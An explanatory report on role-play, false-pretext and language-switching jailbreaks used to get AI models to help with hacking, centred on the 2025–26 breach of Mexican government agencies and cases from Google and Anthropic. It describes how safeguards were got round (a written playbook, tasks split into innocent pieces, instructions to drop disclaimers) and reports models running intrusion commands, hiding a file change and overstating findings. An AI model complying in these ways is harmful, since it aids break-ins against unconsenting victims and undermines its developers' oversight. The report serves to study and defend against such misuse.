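# Role-play and language-switching jailbreaks for offensive security code

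## What are attackers asking for, and what stands in their way?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to produce something its developer has tried to block. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to refuse some requests, including requests for help breaking into other people's computers. Attackers who want that help have claimed to be doing authorised security work, given the model a character to play, or written in a language other than English. In the best-known case, a breach of Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025, the attacker wrote in Spanish, and some accounts attribute the result to the choice of language. Those accounts reflect a broader, common claim that models will write in other languages what they refuse to write in English.

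Outsiders rarely see what attackers type, because the conversations normally stay between the user and the AI company. But some attackers have accidentally left their prompt histories exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a collection of these histories gathered by Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group. The hackers had used AI tools to code software, write malware and hunt for vulnerabilities, and one had built a chatbot to defraud cryptocurrency owners. These attackers were careless, so their prompts may not tell us much about what careful attackers ask for. A lot of what they wanted was programming work, much of which honest programmers also ask for.

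### SQL injection and credential stuffing

Two attacks show how widely the requests vary. VPN Central's *Hacker Jailbreaks Claude AI to Generate Exploits and Steal Mexican Government Data* lists both among what Claude produced in the Mexican breach, though the Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2026) mentions neither.

SQL injection is an attack on the commands an application sends to its database. Most websites store their data in a database and retrieve it with commands in a language called SQL. When a visitor types a name into a search box, the application builds a command to retrieve the records under that name. If the application pastes the visitor's text straight into the command, the database cannot distinguish that text from the programmer's instructions. A visitor can then type a fragment of SQL instead of a name to change what the command does, and read or alter records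 that visitors should not have access to.

The standard defence is the parameterised query, also known as a prepared statement. The programmer writes the whole command in advance, with gaps in it, and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text only as data. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that if somebody types SQL into the search box, the database looks for a customer with that exact text as a name and finds none. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, also advises giving each application's database account as few privileges as possible, to limit what a successful injection can reach.

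MySQL, a widely used database, has had prepared statements since 2004, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from CISA and the FBI. The two US agencies issued it after attackers used SQL injection in a file-transfer product to reach thousands of organisations. They warn against relying on filters that strip suspicious characters from user input, because attackers can often get round them. The flaw is still widespread, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it second, up from third the year before. Attackers can therefore still find plenty of vulnerable sites, which gives owners good reason to check their own first.

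In credential stuffing, an attacker takes usernames and passwords leaked from one service and uses an automated tool to try them on many others. The technique needs no software flaw and works because people reuse passwords. Two-thirds of the users who appeared in both the 2011 Sony breach and an earlier leak from the media company Gawker had the same password for each. Jmanico, Wetter and colleagues, in *Credential stuffing*, distinguish the technique from ordinary password guessing, in which the attacker tries many possible passwords rather than pairs that have already worked somewhere. They name multi-factor authentication as a primary defence. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a correct password alone no longer opens the account.

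### How far a request is dual-use

A dual-use request is one whose answer helps both defenders and attackers. Almost every security request is dual-use, but to varying degrees. A shop owner who wants to test her own website for SQL injection is doing something routine, and CISA and the FBI urge software makers to review their code for this flaw. A tool that tries leaked passwords on other people's services has few honest uses. For example, a company may hire testers to find out whether its own staff have reused leaked passwords, but that test covers only one consenting organisation, and criminals want a tool for attacking others without their consent.

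Anthropic's published scheme for its model Claude Fable 5 sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Requests about the same SQL injection flaw can fall into any of the four, depending on what the user wants to do with it. Fixing a known flaw is benign. Finding one that ordinary tools could also find is low-risk dual use. Writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in, is high-risk dual use. Transferring stolen records to the attacker's machines or tampering with the logs afterwards is prohibited use.

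Anthropic puts credential stuffing in the high-risk class, alongside penetration testing and bug bounties, because security professionals do all of these in their work, and legitimate and harmful uses differ in who does the work and under what authorisation. It intends to block the whole class for Fable 5 until it can better restrict access to users it knows to be honest. All users of its generally available models may still look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, under the terms of its *Cyber Verification Program*.

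If the decision depends on who is asking and with whose permission, a model can't verify the facts it needs, because it has only the conversation. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves the user's stated intent out of the decision. It scores the technical substance of a request on five dimensions: how much it contributes to an attack, how much harm the attack could do, how technically complex it is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users can be expected to ask for it. Nobody can tell from a message whether a particular user is honest, but the last dimension only requires an estimate of how many of the people who send such messages are. The shop owner's request scores well on that dimension and the password tool scores badly, regardless of what either user claims.

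The drawback is that a tester with real permission gets the same answer as an impostor. That may be the right policy for a system that cannot check permission, and Linder and colleagues do count the benefit to defenders in the request's favour. But the tester still needs some other way to prove the permission.

### What authorisation consists of

Security professionals regularly attack computer systems with permission, mostly under one of three arrangements. In a penetration test, an organisation has testers attack its systems to find weaknesses. In a bug bounty, a company or government agency makes a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws to it and follow its published rules. In a capture-the-flag contest, players break into systems that the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable. These contests put nobody's live data at risk, and students use them to learn the trade.

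In the first two cases, the tester has written permission from someone entitled to give it. The permission specifies which systems the tester may touch and often which methods they may use. The tester also keeps a record of what they did, because the client is paying for the findings and has to be able to fix the problems.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* loosens safeguards for approved security professionals, and its application requirements depend on the type of applicant. In-house testers must confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. A small testing firm without industry accreditation must supply, among other things, a redacted statement of work, a test report or a client reference from the past twelve months. Bug bounty hunters must follow the bounty's rules. Anthropic prefers evidence it can independently check, such as an entry in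 a public registry, and warns that a screenshot usually isn't enough.

A sentence typed into a chat window carries none of this. Anyone can write one, and the model cannot call the client to check. Later details can still expose an impostor, especially how they treat the record of their actions. In the Mexican breach, Claude balked when the supposed bug bounty hunter wanted logs deleted, on the grounds that legitimate bounty work requires documentation.

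### Pretext, role-play and language

Press accounts of these attacks tend to conflate three techniques. With a false pretext, the user makes an untrue claim about themselves or their purpose, such as being a bug bounty researcher. With role-play framing, the user gives the model a character to play, such as an expert hacker. Switching languages requires neither, since the user can make the same request in Spanish or Zulu.

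Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) has examples of each of the first two used without the other. Some state-backed attackers told Google's Gemini that they were contestants in a capture-the-flag exercise, or students working on a project. These were claims about the user and gave the model no role to play. An experimental piece of malware sent Gemini automated requests to rewrite the malware's own code. Its prompts gave the model the persona of an expert in disguising scripts, but made no claim about who was asking.

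If the pretext had been true, the request might have been proper. A persona could not make it proper even in principle, because a model playing a hacker has no more right to enter a tax authority's network than a model playing a librarian. Writing in Spanish is normal for Spanish speakers and is not deceptive.

The Mexican case involved all three. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* mentions the Spanish, the bug bounty claim and the hacker persona in one sentence about how the attacker jailbroke Claude. VPN Central credits persistent Spanish prompts, citing a quotation it attributes to Gambit Security, the Israeli company that uncovered the breach. That quotation does not appear in Bloomberg's report, so it is safer not to rely on it. A single incident with all three ingredients cannot show which of them mattered. That would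 require a test that varies one and holds the other two constant, and the results may not match expectations. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined a set of defensive requests and found that claims of authorisation were associated with more refusals, not fewer.

### Writing code and running it

The kind of system the attacker uses also matters. A chatbot returns text, so if it writes an attack script, a person still has to run it, interpret any errors and ask the next question. A coding agent is a model with tools that let it open files and run commands on a computer. The output of each command goes back into the model, which then chooses the next one. Several of the tools in the Talos collection are coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

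TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'* reports that the Mexican attacker relied heavily on Claude Code, together with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for both planning and execution, whereas Bloomberg's report calls Claude a chatbot. Gambit reports that Claude executed thousands of commands on government networks, which goes beyond writing attack code.

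An agent that gives in does the attacker's work as well as advising on it, but a long job has many steps, and the model can refuse at any of them. The agent's conversation also accumulates evidence, such as the addresses of real machines and the data they send back. A story about a harmless exercise should be harder to sustain once taxpayer records appear, though a model that has accepted the story may continue anyway.

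### The layers of protection

AI companies combine refusals with other protections. Anthropic says it writes usage policies, trains and tests its models, enforces its policies in real time, and looks for new kinds of misuse. Four of these protections act on an attacker's request, and each uses different information.

The first of the four layers is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests. The tendency to refuse is therefore part of the same network that would otherwise write the code. The model has only the conversation to work from, which includes the request, earlier messages, the claimed job, the assigned character and, in an agent, the results of earlier commands. A false claim of authorisation can be worded exactly like a true one, so the model can only judge whether the story fits the request. Refusal training is also the only layer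 built into a model that anyone can download, and an attacker who runs such a model on their own hardware can leave out the other three.

Classifiers are separate models that screen prompts or answers for misuse. A prompt classifier receives the request along with any disguise the user has put on it. An answer classifier receives the code itself, so the disguise should matter less, since a script that feeds leaked passwords into a login page looks much the same whoever asked for it. However, the script also does not show whether a client has agreed to the test. IT Brief New Zealand reports that, for Fable 5, a request's class helps determine whether Anthropic allows, monitors or blocks it. Linder and colleagues argue that existing approaches to refusal, many of which rely on broad topic bans, become unreliable when a user obscures the request or splits it into parts that may each look innocent.

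Probes are small detectors that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to each word. Anthropic announced them for cyber misuse in February 2026, and Fortune (2026) describes them as monitoring Claude's internal activity while it generates a response, to flag misuse as it happens. Anthropic also said it was expanding its ability to block malicious traffic. Probes are attractive because a model's internal representation of a request can differ from what its wording suggests. A politely phrased request may still produce the activity that goes with writing an attack. However, a probe cannot supply facts about the user that are missing from the conversation.

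Account monitoring covers a longer period than the other layers. Automated systems and human investigators can review many conversations over many days, alongside what the company knows about the account. A request that seems harmless alone may look suspicious if it is the fortieth about one government's servers. This review requires the company to keep the conversations, which is why Anthropic generally requires data retention for its verification programme, with exemptions for some organisations. When investigators find an attacker, they can close the account, and Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Google also uses what it learns from such cases to strengthen its classifiers and Gemini itself.

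The verification programme's identity checks also apply to the account. They are the only checks that compare a claim of authorisation with documents. Ransomware development and mass data theft stay blocked even for approved users under Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*.

However, monitoring often happens only after the model has answered. It also depends on the account belonging to the person using it. Some of the hackers in the Talos collection appeared to be using compromised corporate AI accounts and access tokens, and a compromised account has the history of an honest customer.

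## What happened in the breach of Mexican government agencies?

Researchers at the start-up Gambit Security discovered the breach while testing new ways of observing hackers online. They found material the attacker had left publicly accessible, including long conversations with Claude about Mexican government systems. The company described the case in a blog post in late February 2026 and published a technical report on 10 April. It delayed the full report to give the affected organisations more time to respond, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

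Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026) has the most detail on what the attacker and Claude wrote to each other. Bloomberg also notes that Gambit Security, the start-up that discovered the breach, published its findings as it announced $61 million in funding. In its blog post, *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), Gambit uses the breach to argue that organisations should put recovering from attacks ahead of preventing them. Gambit was introducing itself to customers, so it had an incentive to make its discovery sound as large as possible. But Anthropic, which had no interest in exaggerating the jailbreak, investigated the claims and confirmed that the attacker had jailbroken Claude. The size of the theft has less independent support, and several of the supposed victims say they found no sign of a break-in.

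### From the first refusal to the first server

SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a security vendor's summary of Gambit's technical report, dates the attacker's preparations to November 2025. The attacker set up a project with prewritten prompts before touching a live system. *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), by another security company, Oasis Security, dates the start of the intrusion to 27 December, based on logs from a server the attacker controlled.

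An early target was the federal tax authority. The attacker wrote in Spanish, told Claude to act as an elite hacker, and claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty that called for a penetration test of the authority's systems. Claude warned of malicious intent. It objected most clearly when the attacker asked it to erase the traces of its work, a request that contradicted the bug bounty story. "Specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags," it replied, in a transcript that Gambit gave to Bloomberg.

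The attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed written playbook instead, which Gambit says got past the safeguards.

Accounts differ on how much the false pretext contributed. Gambit Security wrote in February that the attacker got past the guardrails by posing as a legitimate penetration tester. Bloomberg and SOCRadar both report that the bug bounty story was not enough on its own, and that Claude complied only after the attacker changed approach. These later details make it hard to treat the case simply as a model believing a lie. The use of Spanish doesn't explain why Claude began to comply either, since Oasis Security describes Claude refusing Spanish prompts before it accepted them.

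Gambit's two accounts both give a figure of about 40 minutes, but for different periods. In the February post, it is the time the attacker needed to get past the guardrails, while in SOCRadar's summary of the technical report, it is the time from Claude's first refusal to the attacker's code running on a live government server. The second claim is much stronger, because the 40 minutes would also have to include writing an exploit and getting it to work. It is at least plausible, since SOCRadar reproduces a log from the report in which Claude edited a script eight times in seven minutes.

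An Anthropic representative told Bloomberg that Claude occasionally refused demands even once the campaign was under way. Citing the technical report, the wiki entry *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* says that Claude questioned whether the work was legitimate, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to write particular tools. But Claude also did things very close to what it had first objected to. SOCRadar describes it altering a scheduled script on a compromised machine and then restoring the file's timestamps. This made the change harder to notice, and a real client would have no more use for that than for deleted logs.

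### What the two models did

The attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for different tasks. Claude Code worked interactively, running commands, reading the results and revising its scripts. For GPT-4.1, a program collected data from breached servers, including their settings and credentials, and sent it through OpenAI's API, which lets software query a model without a chat window. GPT-4.1 returned structured reports on what each server was and what an attacker might do with it. The attacker could then give those findings to Claude.

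Besides copying files from the tax authority, the attacker built a service inside its systems that looked up taxpayers in real time, and used it to forge tax certificates containing current official data, according to SOCRadar.

Claude took considerable initiative in the intrusion at Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Gambit asked Dragos, a company that specialises in securing industrial equipment, to help analyse the intrusion, and Dragos examined more than 350 files, mostly attack scripts written by AI. *AI in the Breach*, Dragos' report, describes how the attacker broke into the utility's office network in January 2026 and had Claude survey it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the systems that monitor and control the water equipment. Nobody had told it to look for industrial systems, but it identified the server as a valuable target, researched the manufacturer's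 documentation and tried a long list of passwords. None of them worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further into the industrial side.

Dragos attributes the campaign's success to speed rather than sophistication, since public sources already document many of the techniques. The software flaws were also ordinary. Gambit recovered 20 exploits for 20 different CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities), and some compromised systems were so old that their makers no longer supported them. Monterrey resisted better than the other targets, which SOCRadar attributes to stronger patching, better maintenance and more careful password handling.

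This is hard to reconcile with the February blog post, in which Gambit Security claimed that no amount of investment in prevention would have made the attack impossible. The technical report's explanation is more convincing. In a passage quoted in the wiki entry, it names poor patching, weak credential practices and poorly divided networks as central to the breach, and these are all failures of prevention. The blog post's claim may still be true of the campaign as a whole, given how many organisations the attacker tried.

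### What the figures count

News stories about the breach repeat a few numbers, often without explaining them. The numbers below come from Gambit's technical report, as reported by SOCRadar and the wiki entry.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,088 | Prompts the attacker wrote |
| 5,317 | Commands the AI executed in response |
| 34 | Sessions on victims' live systems |
| About 75% | Claude Code's share of remote command execution |
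| 2,597 | Reports GPT-4.1 produced on 305 tax authority servers |
| More than 400 | Custom attack scripts that Gambit recovered |

The first two figures work out at about five commands for every prompt.

The 75% figure for Claude covers only commands run on other people's machines, not the whole attack. A command can be anything from listing a folder to taking over a server. The figure also doesn't measure how many break-ins Claude was responsible for. Gambit found that the attacker compromised several of the organisations by manual hacking (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). So there would have been a breach even without AI, though probably a slower and smaller one.

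The figures for stolen data need even more care. The best known is 195 million taxpayer records, which Gambit Security also called 195 million identities. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so this can't be the number of living Mexicans affected. It may well be the right number of records, because a tax register can include companies and people who have died. The February post also lists "295 civil records", presumably with a word missing, whereas SOCRadar gives about 220 million for Mexico City's civil registry alone. For the national electoral institute, SOCRadar says the attacker took about 13,800 voter card records and distinguishes these from the tens of millions that Gambit estimates the attacker could have reached, a distinction that not every account makes.

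### Did Claude write SQL injection and credential-stuffing tools?

Many accounts list both tools among Claude's output. HEAL Security's *Hacker Jailbreaks Claude AI to Write Exploit Code and Steal Government Data*, a repost of a Cyber Security News article, is typical: it cites Bloomberg for the outline of the attack but gives no source for the tools, which Bloomberg's story does not mention. Gambit's February post doesn't mention them either, and it does not contain the sentence that VPN Central presents as a quotation from the company. SOCRadar's long summary of the technical report also doesn't mention the tools, though it may not cover everything in the report.

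The only first-hand evidence comes from Oasis Security, which says that Claude wrote SQL injection code aimed at login pages on Mexican government sites and credential-stuffing scripts tailored to the targeted systems. To support the SQL injection claim, Oasis shows a file from the attacker's server that records a successful injection, including the database structure and user credentials it yielded. The file is good evidence that someone carried out such an attack, but weaker evidence that Claude wrote the code, because a file of results doesn't necessarily show who wrote the tool.

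Oasis shows no credential-stuffing script. Its description of the tools also closely resembles the Cyber Security News article, which mentions the same network scans, unpatched web applications and weak logins. Oasis may have found this independently, or it may have relied on press coverage to interpret its files.

In the password attack at Monterrey, Claude built a list from default passwords and details specific to the utility, then tried it on a single login page. This is the closest attack to credential stuffing in Dragos' account, but credential stuffing uses logins leaked from another service. On this evidence, Claude probably did help with SQL injection, while Oasis is the only source for the credential-stuffing claim.

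### How many agencies, and for how long

In February, Gambit Security counted at least nine breached government organisations, and the technical report gives the total as nine. Bloomberg names eight of them: the tax authority, the electoral institute, the state governments of Jalisco, Michoacán, Tamaulipas and the State of Mexico, Mexico City's civil registry and the Monterrey utility. SOCRadar's list adds Mexico City's health department.

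Other counts are higher. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, reports ten agencies and a financial institution. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports eleven government organisations in addition to the utility.

The figures may differ partly because sources define a compromise differently. The attacker reached hundreds of servers at the tax authority. SOCRadar records only that the attacker exploited an email server at the health department and compromised the system managing staff accounts in Tamaulipas. Nine is the safest figure because it comes from the company that recovered the material and did not change as the company's analysis progressed.

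The dates are easier to reconcile. Bloomberg reported in February that the activity began in December and continued for roughly a month, while the technical report dates it from late December to mid-February, about seven weeks. Gambit Security said in February that the nine institutions were affected within a month of the first intrusion, which is consistent with the attacker staying longer. A month is also too short for the evidence in the April report. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gives the hack's length as two and a half months, which would fit only if that included the preparations.

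Gambit also changed its account of who carried out the breach. In its February post, it blamed a small group of individuals, but summaries of its April report describe a single operator. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker or attackers, and Gambit's researchers told Bloomberg that they did not believe a foreign government was involved.

### The denials

Mexico's tax authority told Bloomberg that it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The electoral institute said it had not identified any unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco's government denied that anyone had breached its systems and said that only federal networks were affected, which conflicts with the statements of both federal bodies and with Gambit's account.

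These statements aren't equally strong. Clean logs prove little here, because the attacker wanted logs deleted and Claude helped to hide at least one change. The electoral institute's statement covers only what it had identified, and it could have missed an intruder. Jalisco's statement is a flat denial that conflicts with detailed allegations, so either Jalisco is wrong or Gambit badly misread its material. SOCRadar lists 37 database servers in the state's systems, the records of 17,000 victims of domestic violence, and hidden software that the attacker installed across 20 state agencies.

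The Monterrey utility said that it had detected no intrusions or major vulnerabilities in the second half of 2025. Dragos dates the break-in to January 2026, just after that period, so both accounts could be accurate.

On balance, Gambit's account of the intrusions is more credible than the denials. Anthropic acknowledged the misuse, Dragos examined hundreds of the attacker's files, and Oasis describes material from the attacker's server. But Dragos worked from files Gambit had recovered and focused on one victim, so its analysis doesn't independently confirm the break-ins at Jalisco or the electoral institute. Mexican officials said in December that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, but didn't make clear whether these intrusions were among them.

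### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

OpenAI told Bloomberg in February that its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to use them in ways that violate its policies, and that it had banned the accounts. Gambit's account is hard to reconcile with a blanket refusal. Gambit said in February that the attacker had turned to ChatGPT for help with moving through networks, finding the right credentials and estimating the risk of detection. In April, it said GPT-4.1 had produced 2,597 reports on the tax authority's servers. Dragos also found that OpenAI's models had processed collected data and written up the results in Spanish.

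Both sides could still be telling the truth. OpenAI's statement covers the attempts the company had identified, and it may have missed others. A request to summarise a server's settings looks like routine administration unless the context shows that the server belongs to somebody else, so it would be much easier to miss than a request for an exploit. This explanation is only a guess. If OpenAI meant that its models gave the attacker no useful help, the evidence is against that claim.

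Early coverage made GPT-4.1's part easy to overlook, which caused some of the confusion. HEAL Security, for example, credits Claude with thousands of detailed reports, while SOCRadar attributes the 2,597 structured reports to GPT-4.1. The case is popularly described as a Claude jailbreak, which is accurate but incomplete, because the attacker also depended on a second company's model.

An Anthropic representative told Bloomberg that the hacker had kept probing Claude until its safeguards failed, and that the company had disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. Anthropic also said that it feeds examples of malicious use back into Claude so the model can learn from them, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, included probes that can disrupt misuse.

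It is unclear how much the bans achieved. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, traced a campaign in 2026 against a Mexican transport organisation, federal ministries, and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador, and linked it to the activity Gambit had described. Unit 42's list of server addresses includes the one Oasis examined, which was in use on 27 February, days after Gambit's blog post. A shared address is not conclusive, because hosting companies reassign them. But if this was the same attacker, they broke into another organisation in April and still had working infrastructure in June. By then they were running their own chat interface, which can switch between models from different companies, so losing an account with one company would not have cut off their access to the others.

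## What other false identities have attackers used, and how did the models respond?

The bug bounty claim in the Mexican breach followed a pattern that Google and Anthropic had each described shortly before the attack began, in which attackers lied to the companies' models about who they were. Both companies can search the conversations on their own services, so their reports sometimes record what an attacker tried first and whether the model refused.

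### Contestants and students

In the clearest case, a China-linked actor used Google's Gemini to write phishing lures, set up infrastructure and develop tools for extracting data. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the actor asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities in a compromised system, and Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The actor then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag contest, and Gemini gave information that could help someone exploit the system. The actor later reused this story in many other requests, including requests for help with phishing and web shells (small scripts that let an intruder send commands to a web server).

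Google's report comes closer than any other provider's to isolating the effect of a pretext, because the same model first refused and then helped. But Google does not publish the full exchange, and the second request may have differed from the first in other ways. Models can also give different answers to the same question, so one refusal followed by one answer is weak evidence that the pretext caused the change.

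Google disabled the actor's accounts and other assets and says it has since strengthened its safeguards. It acknowledges that the same questions would have been benign from a real contestant, so it can't simply train Gemini to refuse them all.

Gemini refused requests from TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group also known as MuddyWater, when the group was researching custom malware. The group was developing web shells and a command-and-control server, the machine from which an attacker directs infected computers. Its members claimed to be students working on a final university project, or to be writing a paper or article on cybersecurity. Google doesn't specify which requests Gemini answered after these claims, so it is unclear how much the claims helped.

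The group exposed its server's address and encryption key by asking for help with a script that contained them. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign and disabled the group's accounts.

### Expert personas

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT31, a group based in China, had used role-play by giving Gemini the persona of a cybersecurity expert. APT31 also falsely claimed to be a security researcher trying out a new tool. It wanted Gemini to analyse vulnerabilities and draw up testing plans. The material included techniques for getting past web application firewalls, which filter malicious traffic to websites, and the results of SQL injection tests against specific targets in the United States.

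Interpreting such results is a different task from writing the injection code, and Google says the activity blurred the line between a routine security assessment and malicious reconnaissance. Google disabled APT31's assets but does not report whether Gemini ever refused the group. It does report that Gemini did not comply when another Chinese group, UNC795, tried to create capabilities that violated Google's policies.

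In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a similar approach by UNC2814, in a passage about groups associated with China and North Korea. UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or as an expert in the security of compiled C and C++ programs. The group was looking for vulnerabilities in embedded devices, including TP-Link router software. Google does not report a refusal or any action against UNC2814, but says it generally disables malicious accounts.

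Google calls this "persona-driven jailbreaking", but a persona only jailbreaks a model if the model would otherwise have refused. UNC2814 may only have wanted better answers, which is also why honest users assign expert roles. The same report describes attackers who used no disguise and gave a model more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases so that it would analyse code more like an experienced specialist.

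flyingpenguin's *Mark of the Prompt*, a post on a security blog, objects to Google's use of the jailbreak label. It compares the report to Cold War accounts that called spying "intelligence collection" when allies did it and "espionage" when adversaries did. The objection is fair for UNC2814, since Google gives no evidence that the persona changed Gemini's answers. It is much weaker for the supposed capture-the-flag player, whom Gemini had already refused.

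The malware PROMPTSPY, which infects Android phones, uses a harmless persona instead of an expert one. It sends Gemini a fixed prompt that presents the task as calculating the positions of items on a screen, then uses the answers to tap and swipe on the victim's phone. Google says the persona is meant to bypass safety filters. The company has disabled the assets behind the malware and found no apps containing it on Google Play.

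Google Threat Intelligence Group published another report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, in September 2026. Coverage of it focuses on automation and mentions few new disguises. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a Chinese espionage group that tried to use Gemini to design an automated penetration testing framework, but mentions no false identity. The group did not get past attempting to build the framework, and Google disabled the group's assets. An Israeli news article on the report, ynet's *גוגל*, describes Iranian operators who told models to act as energy-market analysts or experts in psychological warfare to get help with influence campaigns, not attack code.

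### The supposed security firm

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the most ambitious case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that it attributes to GTG-1002, its name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

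The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play, but it was a false pretext because the operators lied about who they were and what they were doing. Anthropic says they had to convince Claude to take part, but does not report whether Claude refused first or what changed its answer.

The attackers also used software to give separate Claude agents small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each task looked legitimate on its own. According to Anthropic, this let the attackers use Claude for parts of an attack without revealing its malicious purpose.

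That explanation is incomplete. Anthropic also says that Claude itself broke the attacks down into these tasks, which would be difficult without some knowledge of the overall attack. Some of the tasks also did not fit the story well. In one example, Claude logged in with harvested credentials, created a hidden account for later access, downloaded a database and sorted the contents by intelligence value. A company testing its own defences would have little reason to ask for the sorting.

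The pretext hid the operation until the attackers' sustained activity triggered detection. Over the following ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### How much of the attack did Claude carry out?

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. Humans chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation or using stolen credentials to go deeper into a network.

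Critics have argued that the AI's role was unclear and the evidence thin, and the report gives grounds for both criticisms. It names no victims and includes no indicators of compromise, the server addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders could use to look for the same intruder in their own records. Anthropic may have shared such details privately with authorities and industry partners, but outsiders could not use the report to check its account.

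The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted. It could be a share of commands, of working time or of some broader estimate of effort. In one worked example, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while a human spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spends two to six hours extracting a database and a human spends five to twenty minutes. These ranges put the human share of the time at about 1% to 14%. Anthropic estimates that humans contributed 10–20% of the total effort, so it was presumably measuring something other than time.

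It is also unclear how much of the work was done by Claude rather than by the software around it. The attackers' framework tracked each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and collected results across sessions. It relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Anthropic cites the rate of requests, several per second at its peak, as proof that the AI was working autonomously. That rate rules out a person typing each request, but a conventional program can also send requests that quickly.

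Claude also frequently overstated its findings, claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully, which must have reduced the time they saved.

None of this suggests that Anthropic invented the campaign, and it was unflattering for the company to admit that a customer had used its product to break into government agencies. But Anthropic also uses the report to argue that defenders should adopt AI, which it sells. The account is good evidence that attackers got Claude to do a lot of intrusion work under a false pretext, but the percentage is best treated as Anthropic's rough estimate.

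Anthropic has since published more evidence with its cases, including indicators of compromise for several groups in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). That report also attributes the November campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group, a more cautious description than the original.

### Was the pretext enough?

Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes a case found by the security company TrendAI. A Russian-speaking criminal known as bandcampro claimed to be an authorised penetration tester and gave Google's command-line agent standing instructions to leave out safety disclaimers. He used the agent in more than 200 sessions in March and April 2026. Gemini accepted the pretext and helped him run a small botnet, a network of infected computers under his control, made up of eight machines at a dental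 clinic.

Even so, Gemini refused some of his requests. When he asked for a program that would spread itself through a network and infect as many machines as possible, Gemini replied that this crossed a line even on a test system. The logs show that when he couldn't get round a refusal, he moved on to something else.

| Case | Claimed identity or persona | Refusals reported | Other methods reported | Prompt language reported |
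|---|---|---|---|---|
| China-linked actor, Gemini | Capture-the-flag player | Yes, before the claim | None | No |
| TEMP.Zagros, Gemini | Student or author | Yes | None | No |
| APT31, Gemini | Security researcher, with an expert persona for the model | None specific to this group | None | No |
| UNC2814, Gemini | Expert persona for the model | No | None | No |
| GTG-1002, Claude | Security firm staff | No | Splitting up the task | No |
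| bandcampro, Gemini | Authorised penetration tester | Yes, after the claim | Standing instructions | Russian |

Only the capture-the-flag case gives real support to the idea that a pretext alone can be enough, and it involved a request for information rather than a long operation. In the two largest operations in the table, the attackers combined the pretext with something else. The Mexican attacker also needed a detailed playbook after the bug bounty story failed. A false identity may get a conversation started, but these cases suggest that it does not ensure the model will comply with every later request.

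Some attackers needed no false identity. The HONESTCUE malware uses a fixed prompt to request code from Gemini through Google's API. Google Threat Intelligence Group considers the prompt unlikely to look malicious to anyone who doesn't know its context. A model may have no reason to refuse such a prompt.

Other attackers could have made similar claims truthfully. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates in computer and communication engineering, so they could honestly have told Claude they were students. Another attacker claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. Even a perfect check of these attackers' identities or occupations would not have shown what they intended to do.

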